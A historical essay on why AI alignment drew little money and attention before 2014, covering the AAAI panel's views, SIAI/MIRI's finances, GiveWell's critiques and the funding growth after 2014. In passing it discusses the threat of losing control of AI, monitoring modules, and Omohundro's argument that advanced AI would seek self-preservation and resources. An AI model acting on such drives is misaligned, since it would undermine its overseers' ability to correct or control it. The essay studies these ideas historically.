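Disappointment with the field's slow progress was the reason most directly related to when researchers expected human-level AI. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly described their field's progress as "somewhat disappointing in its pace", given the hopes of earlier years. Someone who has seen decades of work achieve less than expected will doubt that the next two decades will produce human-level AI. According to the New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), the scientists at Asilomar agreed that they were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

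Daily work reinforced this impression. As late as January 2013, Dechter (2013) wrote in *Is AI scary?* that he was "not remotely worried" about machines designing ever smarter machines, and he introduced this as the view of someone who had been toiling for months on an AI algorithm. People who build a technology know its failures better than anyone else, but they know only the methods they use, and in 2009 most AI researchers were not using the methods that soon transformed the field.

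Arel saw the panel's whole report as a product of this disappointment. He recalled that an era of optimism and, in retrospect, great naivety had followed the founding of the field. He thought researchers had been confined to a narrow idea of AI because no breakthrough had come.

The AI winters probably also gave researchers a professional reason to keep quiet. A researcher who warned in 2005 that machines might soon escape human control would also have been claiming that machines might soon be extremely capable. Similar claims had preceded both collapses in funding, so colleagues could easily have heard the warning as a reckless boast. This is an inference from the field's history, and Horvitz and Selman did not mention AI winters. If it is right, the reluctance did not depend on when human-level AI would arrive, and it would have lasted until progress was obvious enough for researchers to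 talk about powerful AI without seeming to overpromise.

### Doubts about the danger itself

Some computer scientists thought that human-level AI would never come. *The Singularity*, by a theorist, reported McAllester's views and then disagreed with them, arguing that human self-awareness and reasoning are beyond any machine. "We are more than Turing machines," he concluded, referring to the standard mathematical model of what a computer can do. A reader compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who believed that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. He did not work on AI, but the "never" votes at AI@50 show that others shared his doubts about human-level AI.

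A larger group accepted that machines might become very capable but doubted that this would happen explosively. The scientists at Asilomar generally discounted the idea of a single, highly centralised superintelligence, according to the New York Times. Tom Dietterich, a member of the panel, still objected to the explosion metaphor six years later. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) said that people who used it made AI researchers sound as if they were handling a kind of "Smartonium", which would run away like a nuclear chain reaction once enough of it was in one place. He called this an inaccurate picture of the risks.

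If intelligence does not explode, people will have more time to notice a machine's mistakes and correct them, whether the machine arrives in 2030 or 2100. That removes the most frightening version of the danger but leaves others. Horvitz's 2014 list of topics included a slow and insidious route to losing control as well as a fast one. A machine with a slightly wrong goal could also do great harm without redesigning itself, if people had put it in charge of something important.

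### No design to make safe

In April 2001, *Wired* published *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), a profile of Yudkowsky, then 21, and his plans for Friendly AI. Alon Halevy, a mainstream computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, told McCullagh that he was "not concerned at all about AI being friendly or not". He thought the challenges of building a reasonably intelligent system were so enormous that friendliness would be "relatively easy to solve" by comparison.

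Halevy's remark combines the distance claim with the lead-time claim, and AI researchers of the period rarely stated the second so plainly. But a problem can be relatively easy and still take a long time. If, for illustration, building an intelligent machine took 4,000 people fifty years, or 200,000 person-years, and making it friendly took only a twentieth as much work, the second job would still take 10,000 person-years, enough to occupy a hundred people for a century. Halevy may have expected the people who built the machine to make it friendly along the way, in which case these numbers would be much less troubling. In 2008 Legg expected the reverse of Halevy, that making the machine friendly would take longer than building it.

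The lack of a design also made it hard to say what a worried researcher should do. Selman pointed out that the experiments biologists faced in 1975 posed immediate risks, which they could reduce substantially through physical containment and by banning certain experiments. AI researchers had no comparable experiments to contain or ban. Horvitz told the New York Times that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory, but nobody could say which research, because even the most advanced systems of the day were still primitive.

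This is a weak form of the not-yet claim. The panel's members thought some useful work could start, on verification and on defining the problem, but they gave no sign of thinking that it was urgent or that they should drop other research to do it.

### Warnings from outside the field

AI researchers mostly heard about the danger from people outside the field. Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel felt they were too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. In their report, Horvitz and Selman traced popular fears to novels and films about robots, and used Ray Kurzweil's writings as their example of the opposite, utopian view. They cited his book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as examples of what was creating a sense of urgency among the public.

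Horvitz was blunter in the New York Times, where he said, "Technologists are replacing religion." He compared the appeal of their ideas to that of the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. He convened the panel partly because he felt that AI scientists would sooner or later have to respond to these technologists.

Discounting the warnings on these grounds was understandable. Researchers cannot investigate every alarming claim about their field, and some of the people making this one had already predicted dates that would prove far too early. But the source of a warning is weak evidence of whether it is true, and this one had also come from Wiener and Good, who were respected researchers. The objection was to the people giving the warning, so it would have applied equally whether they were warning about 2015 or 2115.

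Researchers also stood to lose if the public believed the warnings. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told the New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opposing sides became entrenched, as had happened over genetically modified food. Horvitz worried in 2014 that anxiety about losing control of machines might slow or even shut down valuable research. He thought that delays in using AI in areas such as healthcare were already causing deaths, and that this harm would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised.

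Coverage of the Asilomar meeting showed how easily the message could be distorted. Members had mostly played down superintelligence, yet the New York Times ran a front-page story under a headline about scientists worrying that machines might outsmart man. *The Singularity*, whose author knew several members, describes the article as a bit like a bad science fiction story.

Hibbard, whose paper AAAI's machine ethics symposium had rejected in 2005, was one of the panel's few critics within computer science. A year after the panel, in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) grouped its members with Kurzweil as experts who were soothing the public. He expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born. But he granted in this essay that people might not need to fear losing control of machines, and he concentrated on mass unemployment,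 robot armies in the hands of dictators, and a society in which the rich could buy greater intelligence. His case therefore did not depend on alignment.

### More pressing harms

Tambe's group dealt with more immediate problems. It wanted more research on protecting privacy, on handing control smoothly between machines and people, and on systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. Waltz's group considered who should be liable when an autonomous system does unforeseen damage, what happens when machines advise on medical treatment or the targeting of weapons, and how people will respond to machines that display emotions they do not have.

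These concerns could take priority over the more distant one, even for someone the meeting had unsettled. Mitchell told the New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic about AI and had thought that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a prominent technologist who feared where the technology was heading, were far off in their predictions. The meeting made him want to speak out more, particularly about the vast amounts of data companies and others were collecting on people's private lives.

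People who put nearer harms first do so partly because of when they expect each harm to occur. If two harms are equally bad and equally preventable, this year's effort is better spent on the one expected next year than on the one expected in 2050. They also consider what people can act on, which is why Horvitz and Selman used the word "actionable".

The panel did not insist on evidence of harm before recommending research. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used AI maliciously, but the panel still recommended research on the threat "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts", including work on security, cryptography and intruder detection. So the absence of accidents cannot explain why its members treated loss of control differently. Most of them thought loss of control unlikely, while they found criminal use easy to imagine. Established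 fields were also ready to work on criminal use, but verification was the only one that could work on loss of control.

### How far the panel speaks for 2005

The panel's views were probably close to what AI researchers believed in 2005, though researchers then paid less attention to the subject than the panel suggests. The field's main methods changed little between 2005 and 2009, and Selman dated the shift in mood to the years after the panel, when machine perception began to work. But public interest in the singularity had been growing. Horvitz told the New York Times in 2009 that something new had happened "in the past five to eight years". Researchers in 2005 had therefore seen no better machines than the panel had, and had faced less pressure to think about where those machines might lead.

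The few earlier statements are consistent with this. Halevy was unconcerned in 2001, and AAAI's 2005 machine ethics symposium and the 2006 AI@50 vote suggest a similar attitude. But this evidence comes from only one interview, one symposium and one conference poll, and none of it shows that researchers in 2005 already wanted the verification work that the panel later recommended.

The panel's evidence is also limited. Horvitz commissioned the study as president and co-chaired it, and the two chairs wrote the only report. They did not publish how many members agreed with each statement. The report also does not mention that the head of the group on control thought an AI chain reaction might be only decades away.

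## How much money and attention did the problem get before 2014?

The alignment problem got very little money or attention before 2014. In the spring of 2004, SIAI was looking for donors to back a $10,000 fund-raising drive so that it could pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary". In 2010, when it was much better off, it spent about $645,000 in total, including on a large public conference. SIAI's accounts are the best measure of what the problem received, because no other organisation of the time worked mainly on it. They are an imperfect measure because FHI and a few academics also did some work on the problem, and SIAI spent much of its money on things other than research.

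American charities must file public tax returns every year. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an entry in its database of these returns, gives figures from 2010 onwards. For earlier years the main source is *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's analysis of the returns for 2002 to 2009, posted on Less Wrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. The outsider ended up wanting to donate, which may have biased the commentary but not the figures.

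| Year | Income | Spending | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | — | — | About $32,000 in hand at the end of the year |
| 2005 | — | — | About $95,000 in hand at the end of the year |
| 2006 | — | — | A drive to match up to $100,000 in gifts ended in February |
| 2007 | — | — | $323,000 from three donors |
| 2008 | — | — | Spending exceeded income |
| 2009 | $632,000 | — | Reported theft of $118,803 |
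| 2010 | $915,000 | $645,000 | Donations of $756,000 |
| 2011 | $946,000 | $956,000 | Donations of $664,000 |
| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 | Donations of $1,006,000 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 | Donations of $1,329,000 |

A dash marks a missing total. SIAI filed a return for each of those years, so the original forms would supply it. The 2009 income figure is the gross receipts SIAI's chief operating officer quoted in an email to GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

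### SIAI's donors up to 2009

SIAI began accepting donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status. Three years later it still depended on small gifts. In *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004) thanked nine donors for their support in March and April. One gave $7,000, another gave $1,200 and two gave $200 each. The other five had pledged between $10 and $150 a month. If all five paid in both months, SIAI raised about $9,160, three quarters of it from one person.

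Tyler Emerson, who had just become executive director, hoped to find major donors to match other people's gifts up to $10,000, for a total of $20,000. So far he had one pledge, for $2,000. In the same bulletin he announced that SIAI meant to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence and had confirmed two members of the team that would build it, including Yudkowsky. Volunteers did much of the other work and met in an online chat room on Sunday evenings.

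Between December 2005 and February 2006, the investor Peter Thiel led an SIAI fundraising drive that matched donations up to $100,000, ten times the 2004 target. SIAI had been paying Yudkowsky through research grants, and in 2006 it put him on a salary. Its total pay for officers jumped that year, then fell steadily.

Most of the money donated to SIAI in 2007 came from Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The outsider who read the returns had expected a broad base of small donors and admitted to being badly wrong. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the analysis, warned that SIAI would have to cut back if it lost any major donor. With so few people giving most of the money, a change in SIAI's income is weak evidence of how worried the public or even the technology industry was, because it may only mean that one rich person had become interested.

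SIAI overspent in 2008, apparently by using up what it had saved in 2007. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey, found discrepancies in the accounts, and SIAI reported that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. That was nearly a fifth of the year's receipts, and more than SIAI paid Yudkowsky in a year. SIAI pressed criminal charges and eventually recovered some of the money, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The 2010 return implies that SIAI started that year with only about $170,000, enough for three months at its spending rate then.

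SIAI probably raised between one and three million dollars from 2002 to 2009. Thiel's drive would have raised $200,000 if he and his fellow donors matched every dollar, the three gifts of 2007 came to $323,000, and SIAI took in $632,000 in 2009. Together that is about $1.2 million, which is a minimum. If SIAI had raised as much every year from 2006 as it did in 2009, and had averaged $100,000 in the four years before, which is generous, the total would be $2.9 million, which is a maximum.

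### The growth of 2010 to 2013

SIAI's income almost doubled between 2010 and 2013. Part of the increase came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In December 2010, he and Edwin Evans, who had given $7,000 in 2004, offered to match $125,000 in donations. The *Timeline of AI safety* counts Thiel and Tallinn as the field's key funders up to 2012.

The headline figures slightly exaggerate the growth because they include sales of assets, which ProPublica lists as $332,000 in 2012 and $366,000 in 2013. The entries do not identify the assets, but they may include proceeds from the Singularity Summit, the annual conference that SIAI sold in December 2012. Donations alone rose by about three quarters over the period.

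Spending fell by $612,000, almost half, in 2013, the year SIAI became MIRI. Giving up the Summit explains some of this. The conference had roughly paid for itself, and SIAI's income from events in 2012 was $295,000, so dropping it probably saved about that much. MIRI took in more money in 2013 than in any earlier year and spent less than half of it.

Over the four years from 2010 to 2013 the organisation spent $3.6 million. In 2021 alone it took in $25.6 million.

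### What SIAI spent it on

Only part of this money paid for alignment research. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, asked SIAI's staff what everyone there was doing. His notes (Karnofsky, 2011) are the most detailed account of SIAI's day-to-day work.

Yudkowsky was turning his online essays about rationality into two books. Michael Vassar, SIAI's president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the academic literature on subjects such as diet. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get SIAI's ideas into academic publications, while Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk were preparing work for a conference on AGI at Google. Jasen Murray ran a programme for visiting fellows, who were working on models of friendliness and on why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations.

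SIAI's pay was modest by San Francisco Bay Area standards. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer about $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. De Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray each received $1,500 a month plus room and board. SIAI's offices that year were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

The staff told Karnofsky that they spent around $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Both rough estimates were low, as SIAI's 2010 return shows spending of $645,000 and income of $915,000. Thiel's gift would still be a third of that year's donations.

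Research probably accounted for between a seventh and a little over two fifths of what the staff said SIAI spent, depending on what counts as research. The low figure covers only Salamon, de Blanc and Rayhawk, who were paid a total of $72,000 a year in cash. They were the only people with both a stated salary and a job that consisted mainly of academic work. Shulman's job was similar, but his pay is not in the notes. The high figure, $216,000 a year, covers Salamon's salary and the whole fellows programme, which cost about $15,000 a month.

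Yudkowsky's salary is the hardest item to classify. In its 2009 return, SIAI listed $83,934, about a year of his pay, as the cost of finishing his essays on Less Wrong and beginning to turn them into a book. (The return also gives his pay as $95,550 because, Yudkowsky explained, a payroll error had put a month of his 2010 salary into 2009.) Most of the essays were about how to think clearly, and he had been planning such a book since 2003 as a way to attract talented people. SIAI therefore recorded the entire cost of its best-known researcher that year as writing for the public. This was not alignment research, though someone who thinks the main obstacle was a lack of capable people could still call it an investment in alignment.

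The Summit took a substantial share of SIAI's budget but little of its donors' money. It cost $101,577 in 2007, when admission was free. SIAI began charging for tickets and taking sponsorship in 2008, and by 2010 the event was making a small profit, though it still took up staff time. It brought in $158,891 that year, so it must have cost slightly less than that, or a bit under a quarter of everything SIAI spent.

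Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was later MIRI's largest funder for a time, similarly believed that SIAI had focused for several years on explaining the problem through public writing, contact with intellectuals and the Summit. It believed SIAI made technical research its main activity only in 2013.

SIAI lacked people as well as money. When Karnofsky asked whether much more funding would let it do much more, the staff replied that they had no immediate plans for using it, though they wanted a small surplus for unexpected opportunities and better living and working space. They said a project to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork and did not yet have the team.

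### FHI and machine ethics

This account lacks a figure for FHI's yearly budget, which could be checked in Oxford's records, but the number of staff allows a rough estimate. If, for illustration, the director and his three early researchers each cost £75,000 a year including overheads and spent a quarter of their time on AI, FHI would have spent £75,000 a year on the subject, or roughly $150,000 at the 2007 exchange rate. The real figure could be half or twice that, but it would still have been smaller than the three gifts SIAI received that year. FHI's spending on AI must have grown after its first technical hires in 2011.

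Public and military grants for machine ethics also still need to be checked. They could be large compared with SIAI's budget, since a single university research grant can be several hundred thousand dollars. But they would mostly have paid for the kind of work presented at the 2005 AAAI symposium, so including them would raise the total without showing that anyone had spent more on the danger Bostrom described.

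### A comparison with general AI research

In 2010 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic science, spent $163.2 million on its division for "information and intelligent systems", according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. That was about 253 times the $644,669 that SIAI spent that year. The NSF division's budget had grown by $12.3 million since the year before, and that increase was about 19 times SIAI's spending.

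The ratio needs several corrections, and they pull in different directions.

Of the NSF division's three programmes, "robust intelligence" was the closest to AI proper. The other two covered how people use computers and how to organise information. Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick, whose estimate AI Impacts quotes, assumed that each programme received about a third of the division's money in 2011. If the same split held in 2010, core AI received about $54 million that year, or 84 times SIAI's spending.

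SIAI's spending was not all research either. The 2011 interview suggests that between a seventh and two fifths of it was, which would be roughly $90,000 to $280,000 in 2010. The NSF's core AI programme would then have been 200 to 600 times as large as SIAI's research spending.

Besides the NSF, the Pentagon, technology companies and other governments also paid for AI research, and AI Impacts has no totals for most of them. It does report figures for investment in AI start-ups from CB Insights, a market research firm, though it had not checked the data. Investors put about $5 billion into these companies in 2016, more than eight times as much as in 2012, so the 2012 figure was around $600 million. That is over three times the NSF division's budget for 2012 and more than 400 times what SIAI spent. Much of the money went to companies applying existing methods to things like advertising.

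The most important correction is that hardly any of the NSF's grants were for human-level AI. A professor with a grant to improve face recognition was not trying to build anything that could escape human control, and would not have known how to spend an extra 1% on preventing that. A comparison with only the money meant for human-level AI would give a far smaller ratio, because the people openly trying to build it were also few and poorly funded. But it would be wrong to leave out ordinary AI research altogether, because the neural networks behind today's general systems were shown to work on narrow tasks such as recognising images.

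The 253-to-one ratio is best read as a measure of the AI profession's resources, not as a comparison of spending on creating the danger with spending on averting it. If the NSF had thought the problem worth a small programme, 1% of this one division's budget would have paid for two and a half organisations the size of SIAI.

### Researchers and papers

Money is an imperfect guide to attention, since philosophers cost little to employ and some people worked unpaid. But the number of people working on the problem was also small. In 2004 Yudkowsky was probably the only person in the world with a salary for working on Friendly AI, and that salary was precarious. By early 2011 SIAI had four people whose main work was research or academic writing, along with a changing group of fellows, and FHI had a few philosophers who worked on the subject part-time. A reasonable guess is that there were between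 five and ten full-time researchers worldwide, depending on how one counts the fellows, compared with 25 members on the AAAI panel of 2008–09.

Their output was small too. SIAI's list of its papers and talks for 2009, which *SIAI—An Examination* reproduces, has ten entries:

- Four were papers for two conferences on computing and philosophy, one European and one in the Asia-Pacific region. Shulman was an author of three of them, on arms control and intelligence explosions, on machine ethics and superintelligence, and on which form of consequentialism a machine should follow. The fourth was about methods of forecasting AI.
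- Four were talks at SIAI's own Summit, two of them by Salamon.
- One was an invited talk on forecasting, which Salamon gave at the Santa Fe Institute.
- One was a mathematical paper by de Blanc on whether expected utility converges for an idealised "universal" AI.

None of the venues named on the list was a mainstream AI conference. Philosophers of computing were willing to hear about superintelligence, and SIAI could provide its own venue, but most of the computer scientists who would have to build any safe machine were not in the audience. Judging by the titles, only about half of the entries dealt with how to make an advanced AI safe. The rest dealt with forecasting, bias or the importance of the subject. The list covers only one year and one organisation, but that organisation had the most people working on the problem, and the outsider thought 2009 was a more productive year than 2008.

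A few works reached a wider audience. In 2008 Steve Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives*, which argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources. The same year Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays that included two chapters Yudkowsky had written about three years earlier. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, came out in December 2009 and was the first to mention Friendly AI. From then on, many AI students had a textbook that included the term.

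### The Singularity Summits

The public was most likely to come across the subject at the Singularity Summit, which SIAI founded with Thiel and Kurzweil. The first was a one-day event at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Six more followed, in San Francisco (2007, 2010 and 2012), San Jose (2008) and New York (2009 and 2011), most of them lasting two days. *Time*, the *Guardian*, *Popular Science* and *Popular Mechanics* published articles on the event or its themes.

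SIAI estimated Summit attendance in its tax returns, so the original forms should contain a head count for most years. The outsider who analysed the returns heard that the 2010 Summit was the largest up to then, and claimed that recordings of the talks reached hundreds of thousands of viewers online. The claim about viewers has no source, and the figure may include people who only clicked on one video.

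Even a reliable count of Summit attendees would overstate the attention that alignment received, because the Summits covered everything from neuroscience to human enhancement. Kurzweil, their best-known figure, was famous for his optimism. Someone could attend for two days, hear a talk or two about the danger from AI, and go home mainly excited about the future. At the 2009 Summit, SIAI speakers gave talks on shaping the intelligence explosion and on bias in thinking about giant risks. Ben Goertzel, SIAI's director of research, spoke about reaching beneficial AGI through virtual pets and robot children.

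Attention did not readily turn into money either. By the spring of 2011, after five Summits, SIAI had raised $9,606 through its page on Causes, a site for giving to charity through Facebook. One of its staff calculated that it was roughly the 350th most popular cause on the site.

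## Did distant forecasts cause the low funding?

Distant forecasts probably explain only a small part of the low funding directly. The person who made the best-documented decision not to support SIAI accepted that human-level AI might be fairly close. Spending on alignment nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, although expert forecasts barely changed. Forecast dates seem to have mattered more in the 2020s, when the largest funder began citing them as a reason to give more.

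Several other explanations could account for the neglect, and a single donor could have held more than one of them:

- Donors believed in the danger but doubted that SIAI could do anything about it.
- They saw no research worth buying, because nobody knew what useful work would look like.
- The subject had no academic home, so donors lacked the professors and journals they usually rely on to judge quality.
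- They thought the danger was unlikely whenever human-level AI arrived.
- Hardly any rich people were looking for problems of this kind.

If distant forecasts were the main obstacle to funding, donors who declined should have mentioned them, and funding should have increased when forecasts shortened. Neither test is conclusive, since people don't always give their real reasons and other things can change at the same time as forecasts. But both are better than assuming that distant forecasts caused low funding because the two occurred together.

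### GiveWell's reasons for not recommending SIAI

Most people who give nothing to a cause never explain why. Holden Karnofsky did, because GiveWell's readers kept asking about SIAI.

*Singularity Summit*, a 2010 GiveWell blog post, said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but it did not consider SIAI a strong opportunity for a donor. In the comments, the writer added that he valued future generations and that a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would be worth a lot of investment. But he wasn't convinced that any proposal he had heard would improve humanity's chances of survival more than ordinary good works do.

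Karnofsky also preferred projects with tangible results in the short or medium term, because backers can learn from those results that they are wrong. That preference counts against work on a machine that nobody has built. However, SIAI could have met the objection even if the forecasts had stayed the same. In 2011 he suggested that if its staff really had unusual insight into AI, they should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software.

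His main worry was what he called "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone tells a story with no serious evidence behind it, but with stakes so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify paying. He was willing to act on small probabilities if he had high confidence in the numbers, and would then pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, an expected loss of one life. But he had no such confidence in any estimate of what SIAI might achieve.

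Another commenter, Nick Beckstead, replied that people can be sure a probability exceeds some threshold even when they can't name the probability. He added that voting isn't a Pascal's mugging, even though one vote in an American swing state has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election. An earlier forecast date for human-level AI would not have settled their disagreement, because it would not have made SIAI's chance of success easier to estimate.

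A third commenter, Robert Daoust, came closest to arguing that AI was too far off to fund. He preferred charities that help people alive today, because their benefits are actual while risks are "only 'risks'". He gave no date for AI, and his objection would apply to any catastrophe that had not yet happened.

When Karnofsky interviewed SIAI's staff in February 2011, he told them that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten human existence. But he was far from convinced that they had the right team or approach. He saw no patents or commercially viable products, and their published papers were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. The staff replied that releasing general knowledge about how to build AGI could itself be dangerous.

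He also gave weight to expert opinion. He said the famous people who ought to know better than he did mostly ignored SIAI's arguments, and the best-placed people he knew personally mostly disagreed with them.

Distant forecasts could have influenced him indirectly. If AI researchers ignored SIAI because they expected human-level AI to be far off, a donor could easily have mistaken their silence for a judgement on SIAI's arguments. This effect was probably limited, because the researchers' recorded reasons for ignoring SIAI mostly did not depend on when human-level AI would arrive. It could still have been larger than any direct effect of the forecasts on donors.

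### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

SIAI's staff named Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, as one of their most impressive supporters. They said he had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas without finding one. Karnofsky thought talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and continued by email until late June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. The published record of the exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains the most direct evidence on whether distant forecasts held back funding.

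Distant forecasts seem, at first, to have caused the low funding. Karnofsky compared SIAI's work, in a phone call, to trying to design Facebook before people were using the Internet. On 15 June he wrote that anyone developing knowledge that would not be useful until "very very far in the future" was probably wasting their time, because by then someone would have built a tool, such as a narrow AI, that could produce the same knowledge far more efficiently.

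Tallinn asked Karnofsky to put a number on "very very far". Tallinn himself saw at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades, and he thought it was too risky to wait when the event would be so large and irreversible. Karnofsky replied, "I don't think this is a key point of disagreement." Tallinn's estimate did not sound unreasonable to him. By "far" he had meant "more in technology terms than in time terms", and he expected many revolutionary narrow AIs to come before AGI even if AGI arrived within twenty years.

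One of Karnofsky's examples was a "philosophy AI", superhuman at philosophy and nothing else, which could quickly make SIAI's existing work obsolete. His argument depended on whether such programs arrived before AGI. Suppose a philosophy AI appeared in 2029 and AGI in 2031. On his view, SIAI would have wasted the eighteen years from 2011, even though AGI was only twenty years away. But if AGI came first, SIAI's work could matter even if AGI didn't arrive until 2100.

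They disagreed most about what kind of machine AGI would be. Karnofsky pictured a program like Google Maps that would predict the result of each possible action, score the results against what the user wanted and display the best plan. A person would then decide whether to carry it out. He thought such a machine would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, but that research on Friendliness would not help with that.

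Tallinn replied that it would be trivial to attach a "master" program that carried out the plans, and that competing groups would be under enormous pressure to make their systems as powerful as possible. He understood Karnofsky to be at least 99% confident that the first AGI would be a harmless adviser that nobody would use to create a more dangerous kind. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability below 10%, and probably below 1%. They kept very different views of what the first AGI would be like, but hardly disagreed about when it would arrive.

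Amodei had a more basic doubt: he thought Tallinn's comparison of safety research to defusing a bomb might be entirely wrong. SIAI's concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI seemed to him so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky added that people can understand a bomb too poorly for their ideas to help the bomb squad. Both doubted that there was any useful research to fund.

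So Tallinn was giving money to SIAI while Karnofsky was declining to recommend it, though neither saw the date as the reason they disagreed. Karnofsky called Tallinn's estimate reasonable but did not adopt it, and a 10% chance within twenty years is compatible with a median of 2050. Even Tallinn thought SIAI had enough money for its work at the time, although he wanted it to look for ways to expand.

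Karnofsky also said he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the technical questions or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I".

### The critique of 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his objections to SIAI on Less Wrong. Its case seemed to him "both wrong and poorly argued", and its record had several features that he associated with ineffective organisations. He thought withholding money would probably serve SIAI's mission better than donating. Karnofsky (2012) described SIAI as believing that AGI might arrive in the next 20 to 100 years, but none of the points in his summary of his own views concerned dates.

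His first main objection was that SIAI's plan would probably fail even if SIAI executed it well. He imagined that SIAI had built an AGI, had a formal argument that it was Friendly, and had asked a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. His second objection was that SIAI had ignored his distinction between a tool, which displays a plan, and an agent, which carries it out.

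A systems administrator commenting on the critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why the distinction between programs that answer questions and programs that act might not last. Whenever one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible.

SIAI largely accepted the criticism of its management. Luke Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, agreed that many of the complaints were correct, "especially re: past organizational competence". He recalled in the comments that when he took over and phoned SIAI's advisers, most said nobody from the organisation had ever asked them for advice. Another commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run SIAI. He said SIAI had been short of good managers, but enough money was available for it to survive until it hired Muehlhauser.

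Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had for some time considered Pascal's Mugging his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters. This matches what he wrote in 2010.

Karnofsky did not give the number of years until AGI as a reason for withholding support in his 2010 post, the 2011 interview or the summary of his critique. When he seemed to do so in the exchange with Tallinn, he explained that he had meant something else. This is strong evidence about Karnofsky but weaker evidence about donors in general, because GiveWell demanded unusually good evidence from charities and Karnofsky spent far more time on SIAI than most potential donors would have. Someone who heard about Friendly AI in passing in 2006 and dismissed it because AGI seemed more than a lifetime away would have left no record.

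### Spending from 2014 to 2016

The growth in funding after 2014 provides a rough test that does not depend on what donors wrote. Seb Farquhar estimated in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts, that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

Farquhar counted only organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk to human existence from superintelligent machines. If an organisation spent only part of its time on this, he estimated the share from its list of projects. He left out ordinary computer science on verification and control, even though the AAAI panel had recommended such work. He tried to count money when researchers spent it, which was often later than when a donor promised it.

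Company spending was the hardest part to estimate. Farquhar talked to researchers about how much of their time they spent on safety and assumed that each full-time researcher cost a company about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. Several important researchers had moved from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In his figures, a lightly funded researcher who made such a move could cost about ten times as much without doing any more work. Research therefore probably grew less than spending.

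Even so, the field grew substantially. In 2014, MIRI and FHI did nearly all the work. By 2016, more than fifty organisations had AI safety programmes, and MIRI's budget alone was as large as the whole field's spending two years earlier.

Forecasts do not seem to have moved nearly as much as spending. The usual median forecast was still between 2040 and 2050 when Grace summarised the surveys in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) relied on Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13, whose respondents answered before spending began to grow. The surveys differed too much to rule out a small shift, but a small shift would hardly explain why spending doubled each year.

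### What changed around 2014

In his slides, Selman attributed the new mood among AI researchers to a series of events, the most important being that machine perception had finally started to work. Researchers had spent decades developing methods of reasoning, search and planning that relied on someone describing the machine's surroundings to it. Selman wrote that even the driverless car that won the Pentagon's 2005 race drove "blind". Once machines could produce such descriptions from images and sound, researchers could use many of these methods in the real world.

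The revival of neural networks caused much of this, and Selman noted that the field had not predicted it. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing in AI on an unprecedented scale.

Selman added that more researchers now saw human-level AI as approaching. This complicates the test, because someone can keep 2050 as a best guess but take that forecast much more seriously after seeing progress in computer vision. But the same progress also gave researchers real systems to study and made powerful AI easier to believe in. Selman listed work they could begin, such as verification or building separate modules to monitor a running system. The increased sense of nearness was therefore only one of several causes of the new mood.

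In 2012, Karnofsky complained that SIAI's arguments were too vague to rebut properly. After Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, GiveWell described it as the most detailed argument for one particular risk from AI and found most of the published replies unconvincing. Many of the critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, which was not the danger Bostrom had described.

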